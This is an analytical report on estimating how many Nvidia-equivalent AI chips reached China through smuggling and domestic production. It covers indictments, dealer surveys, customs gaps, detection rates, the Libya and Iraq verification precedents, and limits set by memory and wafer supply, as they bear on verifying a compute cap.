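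In the Aperia case, Singaporean prosecutors have charged five people and six companies. They say two of the companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If each server held eight chips, a common design, that is about 7,300 chips, not far from the 10,000 in the table. But the new charges concern whether the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime, so a conviction would not prove that the servers reached China.

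Court cases will probably produce more evidence. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has disputed some of the claims. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and might have passed them to Chinese companies. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Yet Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, possibly as a precaution, after US investigators asked for its sales records.

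After the Supermicro indictment, Nvidia said that strict compliance was a top priority and that it worked closely with customers and the government. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia also argues diverted servers often don't stay useful for long, because they get no official support or software updates.

That argument concerns what smuggled chips can do, not how many there are. ChinaTalk agrees that it is unclear how well the chips work in large clusters without Nvidia's help, but says it is also unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. Epoch AI finds that resale prices can be one and a half to two times what server makers charge, which suggests that buyers expect the chips to work.

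### Counting the dealers in China

The resale estimate is possible because dealers in China can sell restricted chips openly. Chinese law does not forbid it, and sellers need to find customers. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

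For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. This implied a total stock of roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and more than one dealer can advertise the same chips.

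Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts and the market could have grown or shrunk. It assumes that each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a far wider range. It raises the top of that range for April to July 2025, when the US had restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million of hardware in those months.

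If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips a year, the market would handle 120,000 chips annually. Both values are near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Some chips bypass this market because the final user arranges the import privately. The researchers assume that about 82% of chips go through vendors, with a range of 57% to 96%, so they divide the total by that share, which gives 146,000 in this example. The simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large vendors can raise the total by more than many small ones lower it.

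The researchers also had to decide how closely the vendors' sales rise and fall together. They let volumes differ between vendors but assumed that all vendors share the same good or bad year. Applying one randomly drawn average volume to every vendor would have made the range of totals too wide, because a single high draw would inflate the whole market. Drawing each vendor's volume separately would have made the range too narrow, because high and low draws would mostly cancel out. The width of the final range therefore depends on this modelling choice as well as on what reporters saw.

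The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the simulation sometimes combines many vendors with large sales per vendor.

### Why combining the estimates narrows the range

Epoch AI gets its final figure by repeatedly drawing a random result from each simulation and averaging the two. It gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. This produces the median of 660,000 H100e and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of that range is higher than the bottom of either estimate's range.

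Averaging two simulations makes extreme results less common, because a low result from one is usually averaged with a higher result from the other. Suppose two independent simulations are each equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million. Each gives 200,000 a third of the time, but the average is 200,000 only when both do, which happens one time in nine. An average of 2 million is just as rare.

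Averaging also raises the median, in the example from 500,000 to 1.1 million, because a single draw of 2 million is enough to make the average large. This is also why Epoch AI's combined median is close to the resale figure even though the diversion estimate has more weight.

The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates measure the same quantity and their errors are independent. The estimates are not fully independent, since five cases appear in the evidence for both. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale in China during the H20 restriction, and some of these may be from the Supermicro servers in the diversion table. Epoch AI says it cannot tell how much the two overlap. Both estimates also depend mainly on smugglers whom reporters or investigators could find. If a well-hidden channel exists, both could miss it, and averaging them would not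 correct the error.

An analyst who thought one of the estimates was right, but didn't know which, could pick one at random in each draw instead of averaging the two. With equal odds and lognormal curves, the 90% range would then be about 200,000 to 2 million H100e. How the two estimates are combined therefore changes the top of the range by about 400,000 H100e. That difference is a technical detail in a study of export controls, but under a cap of a million H100e it would be 40% of the state's total allowance.

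### Other estimates and their shared inputs

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the second, front companies set up as real cloud providers, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of what they buy.

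ChinaTalk estimated the total diverted through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 194,000 to about 1.3 million. It added CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100e, though CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

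Epoch AI's own figures are higher, at 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The difference comes partly from the number of chips (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 280,000 and ChinaTalk's is 216,000) and partly from their type. Epoch AI's researchers assume that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, since the Supermicro indictment and reports from Chinese dealers mention large numbers of them.

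Each group's central figure falls well inside the other's range. This agreement offers little reassurance because the groups did not work from separate evidence. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's, Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and most of its ranges for vendors and sales, and all of them rely on much the same newspaper investigations. If CNAS overestimated what a typical dealer sells, part of the error would carry over into Epoch AI's figure. Agreement is also likely when the ranges are this wide. Epoch AI's runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

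The Supermicro indictment shows how much one discovery can change such an estimate. Before the news, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Afterwards its author raised the minimum, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. The chips had been moving long before prosecutors announced the charges, so the earlier estimate was low because evidence was missing.

According to Epoch AI, CNAS's late 2023 analysis suggested that smuggling was still relatively limited but that larger operations would follow. *AI chip smuggling into China*, an older study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a scenario for such an operation, in which a few front companies posing as cloud providers buy large quantities of chips directly from Nvidia or server makers. US officials now suspect Megaspeed of something similar.

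Smuggling did grow, as forecast. The Supermicro case alone involves billions of dollars, and prosecutors date the conspiracy to around October 2023, when CNAS was still calling the trade small. But a correct forecast of growth doesn't make the later estimates of quantity any more precise. Smuggling also grew partly because the US tightened its controls, which suggests that past volumes are a poor guide to what would happen under a compute cap, since a cap would give a state a new reason to buy secretly.

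### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data offer a check that depends less on reporters and informants. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

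Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. The exporter has reason to hide the shipment, but the Chinese importer has much less, since China does not enforce the American controls. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as computer parts. If they had reached China and the importer had described them correctly, China would have recorded server imports, while Malaysia would have recorded a different export or none.

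The seized servers were worth about $13 million, so the $3.2 billion gap equals nearly 250 such shipments. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. If Chinese importers declared the higher prices that dealers charge, it would represent between 90,000 and 120,000. Either amount would be a large part of Epoch AI's total of 660,000, but adding it to that total would be wrong because the same chips may already be in the table of cases or in the dealers' sales.

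Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. China may list goods made in Malaysia as Malaysian even if they arrived through Singapore or Hong Kong, while Malaysia records them as exports to those places. Goods that pass through a free trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all. Import values usually include freight and insurance, although that could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. A customs category for servers also includes machines without AI chips.

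Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, the gap does not set an upper bound on how many chips arrived. A shipment leaves no gap if both sides misdescribe it or if it enters China undeclared. Chips that travel through Thailand or Vietnam do not appear in the Malaysian figures. The larger of the two numbers also comes from China's customs service. Beijing has had little reason so far to hide these imports, but a government evading a compute cap could change how it records them or stop publishing the figures.

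## Why the undetected share decides the upper limit

An upper limit on diverted chips has to include the ones nobody has noticed. Court cases and press reports cover only detected diversions, so analysts assume a detection rate and scale up the known total. Epoch AI calls the detection rate the biggest source of uncertainty in its diversion estimate, and says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between a rate of 10% and one of 80%.

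### What counts as detection

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that outsiders learn about, even if they learn about it only after the chips have arrived. People also use "detection" to mean stopping a shipment on its way, finding the building where the chips run, or proving to other countries that a state broke its promise, but the detection rate does not measure these.

In the Hao Global case, US prosecutors know about the whole $160 million scheme but stopped only about $100 million of the hardware. Epoch AI argues that learning about smuggling is easier than stopping it, because catching a repeat offender once can expose all his earlier sales. A state can therefore count its rival's chips more easily than it can keep the chips out.

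Inspectors cannot locate smuggled chips from a count alone, such as the 1,776 Hao Global chips that prosecutors believe reached China. Proving that smuggling occurred is even harder. The Supermicro charges are public and detailed, but Liaw denies them and Alibaba denies receiving the servers. CNAS notes that China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, so convictions are a poor guide to how much smuggling took place.

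### Dividing by the detection rate

The calculation itself is simple:

total diverted chips = observed diverted chips / detection rate

Epoch AI's table of alleged cases adds up to 282,000 H100e. If all of those chips reached China, the total depends on the rate as follows:

| Detection rate | Total diverted (H100e) | Unseen part (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 70,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 190,000 |
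| 25% | 1.1 million | 850,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 2.5 million |
| 5% | 5.6 million | 5.4 million |

Small errors in the detection rate change the estimated total most when the rate is low. Lowering the rate from 80% to 79% adds less than 5,000 H100e, but lowering it from 11% to 10% adds more than 250,000. The upper limit therefore depends on the low end of the range of possible detection rates, where analysts know least.

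At a detection rate of 25%, the formula gives about twice Epoch AI's median diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e. Epoch's figure is lower because it first discounts the cases for chips that never arrived and for false reports, which leaves roughly 150,000 H100e. Dividing that by detection rates of 80% and 10% gives 190,000 and 1.5 million, very close to Epoch's 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The assumed detection rate therefore accounts for most of the width of that range.

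The discounts make sense for a best guess, but an analyst setting an upper limit would have to keep every allegation that nobody has disproved, and so start from the full 282,000.

World production puts a limit on how low the rate can be. Owners missing from Epoch AI's database hold about 3.36 million H100e. If the listed companies have the chips that Epoch AI credits to them, no more than 3.36 million H100e can have been diverted, and the 282,000 in the table would be at least 8% of the diverted total. By tracing more owners, an outsider could lower the limit on smuggling and raise this minimum rate without detecting any more smuggling. If only a million H100e remained unexplained, the rate would have to be at least 28%.

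### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI based its median detection rate of about 25% partly on rates for other crimes. Authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these crimes a closer match than the drug trade because they involve financial deception, as chip smuggling does.

The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The simulation probably used the note's range, because that range fits the note's median of 24.5%. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. The discrepancy has little effect on the upper limit because both ranges start at 10%.

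The comparison with tax evasion is weaker than it looks because tax authorities can check their detection rate. They can audit a random sample of taxpayers and compare the results with what ordinary enforcement caught. Researchers have no similar check on a detection rate for chips, since nobody can search a random sample of Chinese data centres.

A detection rate for fraud may also count offenders, whereas the formula needs the share of chips. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, one with 91,000 chips and nine with 1,000 each. Investigators who discover only one scheme have found 10% of the schemes, but they have found 91% of the chips if it is the largest and 1% if it is one of the others.

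Delay in detection is another problem. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges more than two years after the alleged conspiracy began. Epoch AI points out that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the alleged buyer long before the public heard of the case, so a government may have a higher detection rate than outside researchers. But even a government needs time to discover a scheme. Its detection rate is probably much lower for chips diverted last month than for chips diverted two years ago, and a treaty partner would care most about the recent ones.

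The detection rate also depends on how hard investigators look. According to CNAS, BIS's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms even though its workload grew sharply in 2022. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. It recommends rewarding whistleblowers and making export enforcement a higher priority for US intelligence. Both would probably uncover more smuggling, but the old detection rate would no longer apply. If the number of known cases then doubled, an analyst could not tell whether smuggling had doubled or investigators had become twice as good at finding it.

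### Two cases make up most of the total

Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, Epoch AI's table would total only 30,000 H100e, and a detection rate of 25% would imply 120,000 in all.

The estimate therefore jumps whenever a large case comes to light. Without the Supermicro case, the table adds up to 141,000 H100e, which implies a total of about 560,000 at a detection rate of 25%. Including it raises the total to 1.1 million, so an analyst who kept the rate fixed would have doubled the estimate on the day of the indictment, although no more chips had moved. It would be equally reasonable to conclude that investigators had just found a big part of what was missing and to raise the rate, and the data don't show which response is right.

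The size of the known schemes is also little help in estimating how many remain hidden. At a rate of 25%, the unseen part is about 850,000 H100e. That could be six more schemes the size of the Supermicro scheme or nearly 500 the size of the Hao Global one. Investigators would look for a few large schemes very differently from hundreds of small ones. A mistake about one scheme the size of Supermicro's would change the total by 141,000 H100e.

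Even if analysts knew the true detection rate, chance would leave a wide range of possible totals, which simply dividing the detected amount by the rate ignores. Suppose every very large scheme has a one in four chance of coming to light. The two that have surfaced would then suggest a total of about eight. But if there were 22, there would still be a 6% chance that no more than two had surfaced. At the average size of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, 22 schemes would come to about 2.8 million H100e, the same total as for a detection rate of 10%.

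Large schemes may be easier to discover than small ones because they involve more people and attract more attention from sellers, which would help an analyst trying to set a limit. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists his 2,400 chips as diverted, so a seller's attention doesn't always prevent diversion.

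### Estimating the rate from two lists

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With this method, called capture–recapture, analysts could estimate a detection rate for smuggling instead of using one from tax evasion.

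Here is how it might work, with invented numbers. Prosecutors know of 40 smuggling schemes and journalists, working separately, know of 30. Twelve schemes appear on both lists. The prosecutors have therefore found 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If they have found the same share of all schemes, there are 40 / 0.4 = 100 of them. In general:

total = (schemes on list A × schemes on list B) / schemes on both lists

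The two lists together name 58 different schemes, so 42 are still unknown.

The calculation works only if being on one list makes a scheme neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, journalists read indictments and prosecutors read newspapers, which can increase the overlap. Suppose this raises the number of shared schemes from 12 to 24. The formula then gives a total of 50, only four more than the 46 schemes on the lists, and the analyst wrongly concludes that almost nothing is missing. The estimate can also be too high. If prosecutors keep their cases secret and journalists look elsewhere, only six schemes might appear on both lists, and the estimate would rise to 200.

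Neither correction would help with schemes hidden from both groups. Suppose a security service runs another 100 schemes so carefully that neither prosecutors nor journalists ever find one. The lists do not change, and the formula still gives 100, half the true number. A third list could show that the first two depend on each other, but not that all three miss the same schemes.

Epoch AI's lists of diversion and resale cases do not allow this calculation. Five cases appear on both lists, but only because the same reports described both the diversion and the sale, so each case was detected once and recorded twice. Epoch AI explains that even knowing how many of the servers on sale in China came from Supermicro would not reveal the rest of the overlap, because smaller smugglers also handled Supermicro servers. Serial numbers could show which servers were on both lists.

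Capture–recapture also estimates the number of schemes, while an upper limit on compute depends on the number of chips. The smallest scheme in Epoch AI's table involved a college student with six A100s. Forty-two unknown schemes of that size would hardly affect the limit, but 42 the size of the Supermicro scheme would add almost 6 million H100e.

### A state that hides its purchases

Most known cases involve people who smuggle chips for money. CNAS reports that most dealers interviewed by journalists work with several distributors, buy through overseas shell companies and use simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

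A government trying to exceed a compute cap could buy chips through a few trusted companies, keep them in its own buildings and forbid dealers to advertise. Doing so would leave little of the evidence that Epoch AI uses for its resale estimate. That estimate assumes most smuggled chips go through dealers and brokers, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. The known cases are weak evidence for this assumption, because a scheme without middlemen would be less likely to become known.

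By using a separate company for each shipment, a state could also weaken Epoch AI's argument that one arrest exposes many earlier sales. Suppose each shipment has a 5% chance of attracting an investigation, and an investigation uncovers everything the company has shipped. A smuggler who sends 20 shipments through one company has a 64% chance of having all of them exposed (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a state sends them through 20 companies that share no people or bank accounts, the expected share exposed falls from 64% to 5%, or one shipment in 20.

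Keeping 20 companies truly separate is difficult, and somebody has to coordinate them. A government would also face a better-equipped opponent than a commercial smuggler does, since a treaty partner could assign its intelligence agencies to look for the purchases and recruit officials who know about them. The detection rate for a state could therefore be higher or lower than 25%. Setting an upper limit requires ruling out a very low rate, and evidence about commercial smugglers cannot do that.

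Two earlier programmes give some idea of how well outsiders can count a government's secret purchases.

### Libya and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, also ran a network that sold centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Libya was one of his customers. As in government-directed chip smuggling, a state secretly bought controlled goods through commercial suppliers in several countries.

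The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons, did not expose the purchases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that an early version of the IAEA's inspection system focused on the facilities states declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. US and British intelligence got further by investigating the suppliers. In October 2003 the two governments arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be intercepted, and Libya renounced its weapons programme that December.

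The IAEA could then compare the suspicions with the equipment. It found that Libya had received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, along with most of the parts for another 200. Libya had later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, but had received only two sample machines and many parts. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had accurately assessed what nuclear equipment Libya had obtained, but had been less successful at judging how well Libya could use it.

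This is an encouraging precedent for counting a state's purchases. But the intelligence agencies had an advantage because Khan's network supplied several countries, so investigating one supplier could reveal the customers. A state buying AI chips has many more possible sellers. The agencies also learned about the network long before it was stopped, and the first centrifuges had arrived six years before the interception.

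Libya's case cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar purchases went unnoticed. The same difficulty affects Baker's finding that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, because undiscovered failures would not be in the record.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

Iraq tried to conceal a weapons programme while inspectors were in the country. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee most of the disarmament. Iraq at first declared no biological weapons activities, then admitted to a small research project.

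Iraq's purchases suggested something much larger. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, in 1988 alone. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the medium would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Suppliers normally sell hospitals packs of up to a kilogram because the medium deteriorates quickly once opened, but Iraq bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

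UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed the medium and the paperwork. It supported this claim with delivery documents that it later admitted it had "recreated". A potential supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order dangerous strains of anthrax, though Iraq denied doing so.

In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents in bulk. The *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) of UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), says that the evidence collected before the admission included suppliers' information about equipment and growth medium. Iraq acknowledged putting the agents into weapons only after Hussein Kamal, the general who had overseen the programme, defected that August.

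Purchase records thus helped expose a programme that the Iraqi government was determined to hide. This is stronger evidence for procurement intelligence than the discovery of commercial chip smugglers, although exposing the programme took four years and required inspectors with access to Iraqi sites.

The records were much less useful for working out what Iraq still had. Iraq said it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have produced 15,000 to 25,000 litres, based on the missing growth medium, or 22,000 to 39,000 litres, based on the capacity of the available equipment. An upper limit on compute similarly shows how many chips a state could have.

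By March 2003, UNMOVIC could account for Iraq's growth medium to within a few per cent. The Project on Defense Alternatives puts the amount inspectors had not verified at about 2,160 kilograms, or 5% of the roughly 43 tonnes imported. This was still too much to exclude a dangerous stock. UNMOVIC calculated that 7,000 litres of anthrax would need only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, one of the ingredients, or about 0.3% of total imports. Iraq said it had lost 167 kilograms of yeast extract, some of it perhaps to theft. UNMOVIC did not expect further questions about the yeast extract to make the figures more precise.

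Iraq's behaviour made the gap look more sinister. Its December 2002 declaration omitted about 650 kilograms of imported medium. *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq war, records an assessment that the undeclared medium could produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The omission appeared deliberate because the resubmitted document had new page numbers. Iraq acknowledged the import in February 2003 and said it had already counted this medium as lost.

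UNMOVIC concluded in March 2003 that there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist. It based this conclusion partly on the missing growth medium and partly on information about where Iraq had stored its biological agents during the Gulf War.

After the invasion that month, the US-led Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons. Its study *Biological Warfare* judges that Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that it probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent. The group could not document complete destruction, and it found that Iraq had kept knowingly giving the UN false information until the war began. Iraq probably no longer had the stock that inspectors feared, even though it had lied about its past programme and could not account for all its materials.

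The unexplained material was therefore a reasonable basis for a worst case but a poor estimate of what existed. A treaty partner could make the same mistake with AI chips by counting every chip without a confirmed owner as part of a rival's hidden stock.

Chips should be easier to account for than growth medium because they last for years and running a model does not use them up. UNSCOM's work on Scud missiles is a closer comparison. Iraq had imported 819 Scuds from one supplier, and by 1995 UNSCOM had accounted for them all by checking which ones Iraq had fired and which it had destroyed. UNSCOM also received many reports of Scuds from other countries, but it found no evidence for them and concluded that Iraq had received no more. Chips can also be counted individually, but they pass through more companies than the Scuds did.

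An accurate count can also go out of date. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq from the end of 1998 until November 2002. UNMOVIC later reported that Iraq had brought in about 380 anti-aircraft missile engines outside the UN's import controls and used them in a new missile programme.

Iraq also had a way to avoid importing growth medium, which its scientists developed from 1990 using local milk and maize by-products. *Biological Warfare* calls the new medium impossible to monitor or account for under UN verification. Rihab Taha, who headed the bacterial weapons programme, admitted that using it would let Iraq evade checks on imported medium. The Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq grew anthrax in it after 1991, but from then on even a perfect record of imports could not have set a limit on how much anthrax Iraq could make. Any count of China's AI compute that relies on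 foreign sales has the same gap, because China also makes chips domestically.

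## Domestic chip production and the resulting range for the total

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100e by around the end of 2025 (90% range: 560,000 to 1.1 million), roughly twice its estimate of legal purchases from abroad. These chips are made and used in China, so no foreign seller or customs office has a record of them.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. Nine smaller makers have together sold about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. Alibaba's chip business, the largest of the nine, sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk says it was able to derive its domestic figures from company reports, and it expects some of the firms to reveal more when they go public. A government that wanted to hide production could stop the firms from publishing this information.

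### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Tracing purchases can still reveal much about Chinese production, because many of the parts have been foreign. An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the company's best chip of 2025. The dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the HBM came from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea.

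US export controls barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, but Huawei got them by buying about $500 million of wafers (the discs on which factories print dies) through another company, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. The Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, 600,000 single-die 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, contain only 1.9 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied all of these chips, with about a million left over, although SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also made some of the dies.

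TSMC knew how many wafers it had sold, but not who would end up with them. A treaty partner reading its order books would have seen a very large order from an obscure customer and had to ask what the dies were for. Even now the quantity is slightly ambiguous. According to the Taiwanese news report *美商務部次長* (聯合新聞網), at a congressional hearing in July 2026 Representative Young Kim cited an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Huawei had obtained about 3 million TSMC-made AI chips through shell companies. That figure matches the estimate by Patel and colleagues if she meant dies, but is double that estimate if she meant finished 910Cs.

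Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the hearing that the rules clearly forbid chipmakers from supplying such front companies. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and server processors from TSMC. Those aren't AI chips, but buying them abroad leaves SMIC more capacity to make AI chips.

### Counting the memory

Outsiders can estimate chip production better from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million altogether. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or 1.25 million H100e.

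If the count of stacks is complete, this is a true upper limit on the number of Ascends Huawei could build from them, regardless of how many dies Huawei had or how many worked.

Epoch AI used the same stock to calculate how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026, much as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. The chips Huawei had made since late 2024 contained 97 million gigabytes. Epoch AI also assumed that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so producing that many working chips would have used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

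The remainder is sensitive to both assumptions. Huawei could build about 410,000 more chips if it received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, and the increase would be about the same if only a tenth of chips failed.

Some memory also arrived after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues report that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM mounted on non-working chips. Both companies publish their monthly revenue, so Epoch AI treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggled memory and converted it at $15 per gigabyte. The estimated memory would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of a newer chip in 2026. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that the scheme had stopped.

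Smuggling memory can be a far cheaper way to evade a cap than smuggling chips. The newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the computing power of an H100 and needs 96 gigabytes of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory for one H100e costs about $2,900, while the servers in the Supermicro case cost nearly $18,000 per H100e. Epoch AI considers $15 a very low price, but even at twice that, a dollar spent on smuggled memory would add three times as much compute as a dollar spent on smuggled servers. Smuggling memory adds compute only if the state has spare dies to use it with, which China appears to have.

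### Equipment

Purchases of manufacturing equipment show what a country may be able to produce years later. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But EV Group, which makes a related type of machine, is privately owned and doesn't publish such figures.

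Equipment purchases don't show what a factory makes. SMIC uses the same production lines for phone processors and AI chips, and Patel and colleagues say that AI chips take up a fairly small part of its capacity. China also doesn't have to import every machine. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes a Shanghai company's claim that its lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, have processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese factories. The model described in the article is a "dry" machine, which can't print the finest layers of an advanced chip, so China probably still depends on foreign machines for those layers.

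The chemicals and blank wafers a factory uses would, in principle, be a better guide to its actual output, because their use rises with each chip it makes. The published estimates of Ascend production instead rely on dies, memory and factory capacity.

### From wafers to finished chips

An outsider who knows the inputs can calculate the output:

yearly output = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

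working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging capacity is the number of chips that factories can assemble in a year. Epoch AI regards packaging as one of China's strengths, so the calculation below assumes that packaging capacity does not limit production.

The 950DT has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and four stacks of HBM. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Epoch AI's study supposes, as an example, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processor dies work. Defects fall evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. On that assumption, the yield for a die of any size is 0.70^(area ÷ 137), or 35% for a 950DT die.

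Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the chip, a sixth of the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expected it to have in 2026. In a year it would print 17 million dies, of which 6 million would work, enough for 3 million chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT, will supply Huawei with roughly a million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only about 240,000 950DTs. Output would therefore be about 240,000 chips, and more than nine-tenths of the working dies would go unused.

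The next table shows how many 950DTs the same 10,000 wafers a month would produce in a year at other yields and with more memory.

| Die yield | 1 million stacks | 4 million stacks | 16 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250,000 | 860,000 | 860,000 |
| 35% | 250,000 | 1.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million |

Yield matters a great deal when memory is plentiful, but makes no difference when memory is scarce unless yield falls below about 3%. SMIC doesn't publish its yield.

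The formula helps in setting an upper limit because a ceiling on any one input is also a ceiling on the output. Epoch AI notes that its memory-based figures remain upper bounds on domestic output if dies or packaging turn out to be scarcer than memory. They may be scarcer, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the main constraint until 2028 is advanced manufacturing capacity, according to 世界新聞網's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

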